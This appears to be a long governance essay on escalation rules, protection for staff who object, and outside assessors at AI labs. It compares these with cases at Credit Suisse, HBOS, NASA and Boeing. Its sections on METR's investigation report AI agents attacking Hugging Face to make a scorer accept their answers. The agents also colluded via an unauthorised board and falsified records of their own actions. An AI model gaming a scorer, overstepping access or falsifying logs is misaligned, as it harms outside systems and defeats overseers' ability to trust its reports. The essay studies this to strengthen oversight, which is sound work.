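The business was afraid of losing Archegos as a client. When the credit risk department suggested asking for another $1 billion of margin, the business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The head of risk in the business had been a salesman who looked after Archegos, and he remained its main contact, so he was responsible both for pleasing the client and for deciding how seriously to take its breaches.

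The second line was formally independent, but its senior staff repeated the business's reasons for patience. They pointed out that Archegos had always paid on time and that the bank could demand more margin at three days' notice. The bank never used that right, which the business called a "nuclear" option.

The oversight committee discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again on 8 March 2021. At the second meeting it decided to ask for $250 million, a twelfth of what the existing rules would have required, if Archegos made no progress towards stricter margin rules. Nobody at the meeting could later recall where the figure came from. The committee could refer a case to the investment bank's chief executive only if its members disagreed, so the warning went no further when the business and risk staff agreed on a weak response.

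The directors thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank about the full extent of its positions, and they declined to estimate how much earlier action would have saved. But Credit Suisse had enough information to act, and it was still letting Archegos increase its risk. In the last two weeks, Archegos added $1.48 billion of bets on rising shares. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank also paid Archegos $2.4 billion from gains on its positions, and both lines approved the payments.

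### Designing an escalation rule

An AI lab should write its triggers before anyone has a result to defend. For the biologist's filter, a trigger might send any answer that gives real help with a weapon to the safety team the same day, even if an engineer thinks the logs are wrong. The model team should need the challenger's agreement to change a trigger, and the old trigger should still apply to any breach already open. Under that rule, Credit Suisse could have adopted the milder crash scenario for future reviews but would still have had to deal with Archegos under the stricter one.

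Warnings should depend on more than one measure. Three weeks before Archegos defaulted, Credit Suisse's model estimated its potential exposure to the fund at near zero, so a rule based only on that measure would not have triggered a warning. But the estimated loss in a hypothetical crash was still over its limit. A breach should also be treated as more serious the longer it lasts. Credit Suisse later decided that breaches of the exposure limit above $10 million must go to its executive board, and then to the board's risk committee, if staff hadn't fixed them within five days. That rule would have alerted top management to Archegos in April 2020, about 11 months before the default.

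Written triggers will also miss behaviour that nobody imagined. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a later case in which agents had filled a German wiki. The European code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but this case didn't fit neatly into either category. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. A lab therefore needs a final trigger for any behaviour that staff can't explain, even if it has done no harm.

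Challengers also need to see the raw data. Credit Suisse's credit risk staff couldn't see Archegos's individual positions in their systems and had to ask the business to run special crash tests. The risk committees worked from figures four to six weeks old. The directors found no evidence that the head of risk in the business had told the risk department about the $3 billion estimate. The biologist should be able to read the model's test logs and repeat a test without asking the model team. Wider access to a dangerous model creates a security risk, so the lab might give him read-only access and record what he opens.

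A concern should have two routes upward. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns expects managers to pass them on promptly, which works well if the manager agrees that there is a problem. The engineer who saw the odd answers should also be able to send them straight to the safety team, and the biologist should be able to reach the board's committee without going through his manager. At Credit Suisse, the analyst did speak up, but more senior people didn't pass the warning on. The bank has since required that when the business tries to appeal a risk decision to a more senior risk manager, the appeal goes to the chair of the board's risk committee. This makes it harder for the business to seek out a more lenient decision.

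Finally, activity should stop while people argue about a serious warning. Stopping can cause harm, so the rule must specify exactly what stops. The credit risk analyst worried that Archegos might have to sell its holdings if several banks demanded more margin at once. Credit Suisse could still have refused to let Archegos add to its positions during the dispute. A lab can usually pause a test with less trouble, as long as it keeps the logs. Someone other than the test's owner should approve the restart, after asking whether anyone has explained the behaviour as well as repaired the damage.

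### What false alarms cost

Credit Suisse's staff had some reason to distrust the warnings. The bank changed its method for calculating potential exposure in January 2020, and faulty data produced some alarming but wrong figures. Staff got used to either ignoring each large number or checking it, a process the analyst called "frustratingly long". An internal audit that October found 1,004 open breaches of credit limits across the bank's trading business. The 180 caused by new trading or changes in collateral had been open for an average of 47 days, and the 824 caused by market movements for an average of 100. Archegos was easy to overlook on a list that long. If the bank had sent the whole list to the board, the directors would probably have learned to ignore it too.

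Pauses can be worthwhile even when most alerts are false, though. If a pause costs *c* and prevents harm worth *h* when the alert is real, it pays off on average whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds *c*/*h*. Suppose a lab gets 100 severe alerts a year, of which two are real. Responders clear 80 of the false ones within half an hour and pause the test for the other 20 alerts, including both real ones. Each pause costs $100,000, and each real incident would cause $20 million of harm. The pauses cost $2 million a year and prevent $40 million of harm, even though 18 of the 20 are unnecessary.

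The head of the model team might set a higher threshold for pausing. If only $500,000 of the harm from each incident fell on the company, she would want at least a 20% chance that an alert was real before pausing. An alert that responders can't clear has a 10% chance of being real, so she would carry on, even though any chance above 0.5% justifies a pause when the harm to everyone affected is counted. She can be honest and calculate correctly and still set the threshold 40 times too high, which is a strong reason not to let her set it alone.

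The example assumes that responders never clear a real alert. Clearing just one would do as much harm as 200 pauses, so a lab should worry more about hasty clearances than about unnecessary pauses. Hasty clearances become more likely as the number of alerts grows. At 1,000 severe alerts a year, the on-call staff would have to judge nearly three a day, and most would be false.

The pauses may also disrupt research less than responding to an incident later. Stopping one test on 27 June would have delayed some results. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack and of models derived from it. It later described the wider response as a significant cost to its research.

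A lab can prevent many false alarms by registering planned tests in advance. AINews reported that when OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to monitor its internal agents, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts and none triggered the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from staff deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. But registration should excuse only the behaviour the test is meant to produce, where it is meant to happen. Registering a hacking test can excuse an attack on its assigned target, but an agent that contacts other agents or reaches the internet without permission should still set off the alarm.

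## Protecting staff who object

Escalation rules only work if staff are willing to use them. The engineer who sees the model answer a dangerous question may know where to send a warning but say nothing, because a colleague who sent one last year no longer works there. The biologist, who has to object more often, has the same worry.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside assessor OpenAI had asked to examine the attack. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

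OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group.

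The researchers describe narrower accusations, which they say they heard only when they lost their jobs:

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff didn't remove it when she asked |

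Korbak says he got no details and nothing in writing. The inquiry reportedly began after OpenAI treated a September article about the design of its Astra model as a possible leak. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The staff found disappearing messages between some of the researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, which had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. The three deny being the article's source.

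Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have authorised Korbak to talk to METR, and he may still have sent something he shouldn't have. Disappearing messages make this hard to settle, because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove what did or didn't leave the company.

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which policy they broke. It also matters how many other employees had done the same things, because if dozens of staff use disappearing messages or still have access to an inbox they no longer need, a manager can choose whom to punish and use a real violation as a pretext.

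No independent finding had settled the dispute when twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and set a deadline of 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also said two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Protection from dismissal wouldn't have helped those two employees, who needed an answer from someone other than the executives responsible for the schedule.

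### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. But OpenAI employees also had earlier cases in mind. The company dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for sharing a document with three outside researchers. TheZvi's *OpenAI #8* recounts his account that he had already received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about poor security. He also says he was told that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned again.

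In early 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of erotic content on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", KFGO reported. In each of these cases, OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to the objection, and that reason may have been true. Colleagues usually can't find out whether it was, so the cautious ones will assume that the person was punished for objecting.

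How much fear of dismissal harms safety depends on how many people can see a problem. Suppose each person who notices a fault has a 60% chance of reporting it, and a well-publicised dismissal cuts that to 20%. If five people notice the fault and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it falls from 99% to 67%. If only one person notices, it falls from 60% to 20%. The warnings most likely to be lost are therefore those that only a specialist could give, and companies hire safety staff mainly to give such warnings.

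### Paul Moore and HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS until November 2004, when the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him. Moore said he had warned that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. Crosby attributed the dismissal to a reorganisation of the risk function. The new group risk director came from the sales side of the bank.

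Moore brought a legal claim, and HBOS settled it on terms that required him to keep quiet. The bank also asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate his allegations. KPMG rejected them, and the Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, accepted that conclusion. But KPMG was also the bank's auditor. If it had upheld the allegations, it might have lost a valuable client and had to explain why its own audits hadn't raised similar concerns.

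HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008 and survived only through a takeover by Lloyds and a government rescue. Moore went public in evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2009. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the regulator, resigned from that post almost immediately.

In April 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards published a report on HBOS, *An accident waiting to happen*. It found that the risk function had lower status than the business divisions, that successive group risk directors lacked experience of risk work, and that these weaknesses resulted from the bank's design. It held Crosby responsible for that design. A 2015 report by Britain's financial regulators also criticised the bank's risk management and its board's failure to challenge executives.

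These findings support Moore's general complaint about how HBOS treated its risk staff. They are weaker evidence of why Crosby dismissed him or whether heeding him would have saved the bank. The largest losses came from lending to companies, much of it on commercial property, while many of Moore's warnings were about sales to ordinary customers.

Even this partial vindication took more than eight years. A lab can't rely on later inquiries to protect objectors, because by then they have lost their careers and it is too late for the lab to act on their warnings. The commission's final report recommended that each bank make a non-executive director, preferably the chairman, responsible for its whistleblowing procedures and for protecting the people who use them. British regulators made a version of this compulsory for large banks in 2016.

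### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

At the NRC, the process for filing a differing professional opinion, the agency's form of formal dissent, works roughly as follows:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement informally with a manager.
2. If that fails, the employee submits a written statement of the agency's position, the opposing view, and what could go wrong if the agency doesn't change course.
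3. A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who weren't involved in the decision. The employee can propose candidates, and one of them normally joins the panel.
4. The panel interviews the employee and others, then writes a report.
5. The senior manager decides and explains the decision in writing.
6. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official.

Letting the employee help choose the panel is probably the most useful detail for an AI lab. If the head of the model team alone chose who reviewed the biologist's objection, she could pick three people who already agreed with her.

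Michael Peck's case shows how the process works when the objector loses. Peck, a former NRC senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the California coast, argued that new evidence about nearby earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. He wanted it shut down until the operator could show otherwise. He first used a separate procedure called non-concurrence, which lets staff attach an objection to a draft document before the agency issues it. He then filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013. The panel disagreed with him, and the NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014.

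Peck got a review by people outside his management chain, an appeal, and written reasons that outsiders could later examine. But the process took 14 months, and the plant kept running throughout. That may be acceptable when the dispute is about a rare earthquake and the agency has already checked for immediate danger.

To find out whether such a procedure works, a lab should compare the later pay, promotions and resignations of people who used it with those of similar colleagues who didn't. Counting the dissents filed each year wouldn't show this, because a low count could mean either that managers settle most disagreements informally or that staff expect filing to harm their careers.

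### NASA's separate chain of engineers

NASA needed a faster arrangement, because a launch can't wait months for a panel. In January 2003, foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the damage, but mission managers didn't pursue their requests. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers in effect had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have asked for proof that it was safe. It recommended an independent authority to own the technical requirements and decide on any exceptions. Without one, the managers responsible for the schedule could also relax the rules that slowed them down.

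NASA's current version is called technical authority. A programme manager runs the programme and its budget. Engineering, safety and medical specialists work alongside the manager but answer to a separate chain of command on technical matters, with funding the programme doesn't control. A manager who wants an exception to a requirement needs the approval of the relevant authority. If the two disagree, the dispute goes up both chains together. If nobody lower down can settle it, the NASA administrator decides.

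Any team member at NASA can also register a formal dissent. The agency's rules distinguish between people who agree with a decision, those who disagree but will support it, and those who disagree strongly enough to want someone more senior to decide. The distinction is useful because managers often take silence at the end of a meeting for agreement. An AI lab could ask each safety specialist at a release meeting which of the three positions they hold, and record the answers.

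In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, refused to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery. They worried that foam could break off again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and decided to launch. Neither man appealed, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

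A safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin's decision was right, since even risky launches usually succeed. NASA did handle the disagreement much better than in 2003, though. The objections reached the person who made the decision, everyone knew who had accepted the risk, and the objectors kept their jobs. Scolese later became NASA's acting administrator. But both men were among the most senior people at the agency, so their experience is weak evidence of how a junior engineer would fare.

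### Boeing staff who acted for the regulator

The biologist would be in a harder position if he worked for the head of the model team and also signed the safety approval. Some Boeing engineers have a similar double role. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets selected employees of the manufacturer approve some of the work on its behalf. The Boeing engineers know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them.

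Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose of each plane down. A September 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives cited an internal Boeing survey from November 2016. In the survey, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it.

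The survey measures the pressure people felt, so it can't show how many approvals that pressure changed. The committee also found that in a simulator test years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the regulator.

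Congress changed the law in December 2020 to forbid managers from interfering with these employees and to protect their direct contact with the FAA. Boeing also reorganised how it supervised them. An expert panel that reported to the FAA in February 2024 thought the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but not enough, because managers could still affect the employees' salaries and furlough rankings.

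### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers may not punish certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they are protected even if they turn out to be wrong.

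The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Applied to the earlier example, the act works like this:

| Disclosure | Does SB 53 protect it? |
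|---|---|
| The biologist tells his manager that the filter could let an amateur make a weapon capable of killing thousands | Yes |
| He tells the attorney general the same thing | Yes |
| He tells an outside assessor | No, unless the assessor is also one of the listed recipients |
| He tells a newspaper | No |
| An engineer with no safety duties tells the attorney general | No |
| The biologist tells his manager about a flaw that might injure ten people | No, unless it also breaks the act |

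Another California law gives the engineer some of the missing protection, because it covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a manager, but many AI dangers aren't illegal. In June 2024, current and former AI company staff asked for protection when they raised concerns internally or with the public, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). SB 53 provides much of the protection they wanted for raising concerns internally, but none for raising them with the public.

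The act might therefore do little for Korbak and Balesni if OpenAI dismissed them for what they told outsiders. It would help them more if they could show that they had also reported a catastrophic danger internally and that the report contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is demanding, but employees first have to find a lawyer and connect their report to the dismissal while out of work.

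Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. These intervals are too long when a release is two weeks away. Anonymity is also weak protection for a specialist, because only two or three people may know enough to have written the report.

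The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and former staff, and since 2 August 2026 it has protected those who report breaches of the AI Act. The recipient must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of the law, so the directive may not protect a researcher who thinks a lawful release is reckless.

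These protections don't help employees who think they have signed away the right to use them. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) reports that OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 that the company had used illegally restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts or policies to prevent the disclosures it protects. A lab should tell departing staff this in the exit agreement, since few will have read the act.

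### The case for confidentiality

AI companies do have secrets worth protecting. A rival could copy the design of a model, and a criminal could use the biologist's description of how to get past the filter. OpenAI had particular reason for concern in the autumn of 2026, because a few weeks before the dismissals became public, one of its engineers was under arrest on suspicion of bugging a meeting room that executives used. A company that let every employee decide alone what to send outside would soon lose control of its most dangerous information, and it would probably respond by giving outside assessors less access.

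But a confidentiality rule can cover far more than it needs to. The biologist's conclusion that the filter doesn't work is much less sensitive than the five questions he used to defeat it. If the company treats them as equally secret, he can't tell an assessor about the problem without risking his job. The company should list in advance what each assessor may see, provide a channel for messages to assessors, and keep a record of those messages. It should also name someone who can clear other material within a day. Staff would then have little reason to use disappearing messages, and breaking the rules would be better evidence of bad intent.

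According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Under such a system, he could have shown that he had permission, or OpenAI could have shown that he had exceeded it.

### The minimum a procedure needs

A workable dissent procedure can be simple, but it should give the objector a written answer that addresses the evidence, from someone who can change the decision. If the biologist says that splitting a question defeats the filter, the answer should state whether anyone repeated the attack and what happened, not just that the concerns were considered.

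The manager's answer to an objection needs a deadline that comes before the decision takes effect. Two working days may be enough for a release, and a few hours for a test that is already running. If the manager misses the deadline for a serious objection, the release should wait. Lesser objections can be recorded and answered later, so that one person can't hold up every minor update.

Staff who object should be able to appeal beyond the manager concerned. Korbak says he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, who would ordinarily be among those hearing a safety researcher's complaint. A director on the board's safety committee could hear the appeal, with help from a technical specialist whom both sides accept. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety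 and Security Committee, among other bodies, but only after losing their jobs.

A company should get a neutral review before it dismisses anyone who has raised a serious safety concern in the past year. The same review should come before demotions, pay cuts and loss of access, because a company can push people out without dismissing them. The board's committee should choose the reviewer, who shouldn't be the company's auditor or its usual law firm. Removing senior challengers may also require the board's approval, but junior staff need at least this review.

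The reviewer should give the employee the accusation in writing and hear their reply. The company then has to show which rule the employee broke, that the employee could reasonably have known about the rule, and how the company treated others who did the same. If the company fears a leak, it can suspend the employee's access on full pay during the review. Secrecy is no reason to skip the review, because the reviewer can read confidential messages that the company would never publish.

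Some employees will abuse the procedure. A poor performer who expects to be dismissed could file a safety objection to delay it. If the review takes two weeks, the company pays him for two more weeks and can then dismiss him with a stronger defence against any claim of retaliation. That cost is small compared with a legal dispute, or with a specialist deciding not to report the next fault.

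## Using outside assessors

Outside assessors are organisations that examine a developer's models, safeguards or incidents without being part of it. Their main attraction is that the developer's chief executive cannot dismiss their staff or cut their bonuses, as he can with the biologist. When internal challenge is weak, they can take a finding to the board or the public without going through managers who don't want to hear it. They can also compare companies. METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face attack, had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

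An outside assessor still depends on someone for payment, access and repeat work. If the company under review provides all three, the assessor has some of the same reasons to be lenient as an employee.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the state's environmental regulator. The regulator required certain factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution and reported the readings. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution readings could lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

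The researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, each factory got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a common fund. Independent engineers returned to some of the factories to repeat the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

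The factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That is roughly enough to move a factory from being cleaner than half of the others to being cleaner than 58% of them. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system worked, because random assignment, the common fund and the repeated readings were introduced together. The flat fee was also higher than the usual market price, so auditors could better afford to do the work properly. Random assignment may have been enough, since an auditor can't keep a client by pleasing it if the client doesn't choose the auditor. Or the repeated readings may have made lying too risky, whoever paid. The accuracy bonus started later, but comparing the two years is only a rough test of its effect, because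 auditors were also gaining experience with the system. An AI company that pays into a common fund but still picks its assessor therefore can't expect an 80% improvement.

Two other differences matter for AI. A second engineer can repeat a reading from a chimney, but no similar instrument exists for checking a judgement that a model's risk is low. The regulator could also punish the factories, and more truthful audits might not have reduced pollution if nobody had been able to act on them.

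### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had few of these protections when OpenAI asked them to examine the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at the company over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the assessors read came from the final week of that period.

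METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated. It therefore excluded the most important questions about independent challenge, including why staff had let the tests continue after the early warnings.

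The day before the first visit, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation needs. According to The Decoder, this included running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data, and METR acknowledged that the work could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the assessors spoke to nine researchers in some depth but couldn't run the main model behind the attack. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of that model too.

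OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than 100 in METR's private version. METR kept the right to describe the main terms of the agreement, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

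Even on these terms, the assessors added a good deal. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covered the sequence of events and the company's failure to notice the attack. METR and Redwood gave a fuller account of the agents' motives. OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test. The assessors found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the automatic scorer accept them.

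About 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The assessors also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, although the ones the assessors noticed were small, obvious tests. That should worry any company that relies on such records to monitor its models.

The assessors also got OpenAI to provide better data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that these were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check the new set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other assessors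 could use a similar check when a company chooses the records they see.

Because the assessors had little time and a lot to read, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but couldn't rule it out.

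Critics argued that nobody should call the investigation independent, because OpenAI set its limits, could edit out information and could decide not to invite the assessors again. METR partly conceded the point. It wrote that its worry about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders had affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. The embedded biologist faced the same pressure to protect his access.

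### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much longer at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the twofold estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

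Anthropic's public risk report in August was more reassuring than the private version, which METR could read. The public report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

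In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold. They also objected to the wording "not yet by a factor of 2", which is true of 1.97 but suggests a comfortable margin. An internal reviewer could have made the same objection, but outsiders would probably never have learned of it.

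The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

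| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days over three visits | 11 weeks |
| Subject | The agents' behaviour in one attack | How much AI speeds up research |
| Staff interviewed | Nine | About 15 |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | None, but free model use |
| Company's control over the text | Could redact non-public information | Could redact non-public information |
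| Main limitation | Many questions out of scope, and no access to the main model | Most of the best evidence redacted |

### Assessors who stay

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give outside assessors the kind of ongoing access employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks. In October, Anthropic said it had started giving METR such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions. The company can therefore remove much of the support for a conclusion it dislikes, though not the conclusion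 itself.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and the two organisations are socially too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees.

The closeness is a real risk, but it hasn't kept METR from publishing unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. The November review was also critical. The objection about access is harder to answer. Federal Reserve examiners became too deferential even though banks can't tell them to leave. METR's staff are in a weaker position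 because they lack that protection, and their on-site work has only just begun.

OpenAI's arrangement with METR in the summer was different because it involved short visits to investigate one incident. When OpenAI or any other developer commits to placing assessors inside the company, its board should ask who they are, when they start, which systems they can open and who can end their access, because a commitment without those details doesn't yet provide any challenge.

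### Setting the terms

**Access.** Assessors with wide access can find problems that nobody thought to mention. At OpenAI, METR couldn't search the company's systems itself and had to request each set of data. Wide access carries the same security risk for outside assessors as for internal challengers, but using company equipment and logging what assessors open can reduce that risk without limiting them to what the company selects. The company should also agree on computing power with assessors in advance. After METR asked for more, OpenAI eventually let it process ten times as much text per minute, which made a large difference.

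**Payment.** A fee from the developer lets an assessor hire enough specialists, but it also gives the assessor a financial reason to keep the developer happy. METR refuses payment for this reason, so it has to find other money and can cover fewer companies. Free use of the developer's models creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, if the assessor uses them only for the investigation. A common fund, as in Gujarat, would pay assessors without making them depend on the developer they assess. But there are only a handful of leading AI companies, so one large contributor could threaten to leave, and a regulator may have to make contributions compulsory.

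A company that sets narrow questions for an outside assessor can get answers quickly, while people still remember what happened, but it can also leave out whatever would embarrass it most. A reasonable compromise is for the company to name the incident or risk and for the assessor to decide which dates and evidence are relevant. If the company refuses to extend the investigation, the assessor should be able to publish the request and the refusal.

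Some redactions in an assessor's published report protect real commercial secrets, but the company decides what counts as one and may be tempted to redact evidence that makes it look bad. At a minimum, the assessor should be free to publish its conclusions and state which of them depend on redacted evidence. The board's safety committee should receive the full text directly from the assessor, and someone outside the company's management should settle disputes over redactions.

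Few organisations have the right skills, and developers know which ones do. Besides METR, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as current assessors. Choosing at random from such a short list could assign hacking specialists to judge a biological risk. The board's committee or a regulator could instead choose from the organisations qualified for the job and appoint one for a fixed term, so that the company can't drop it after a critical report.

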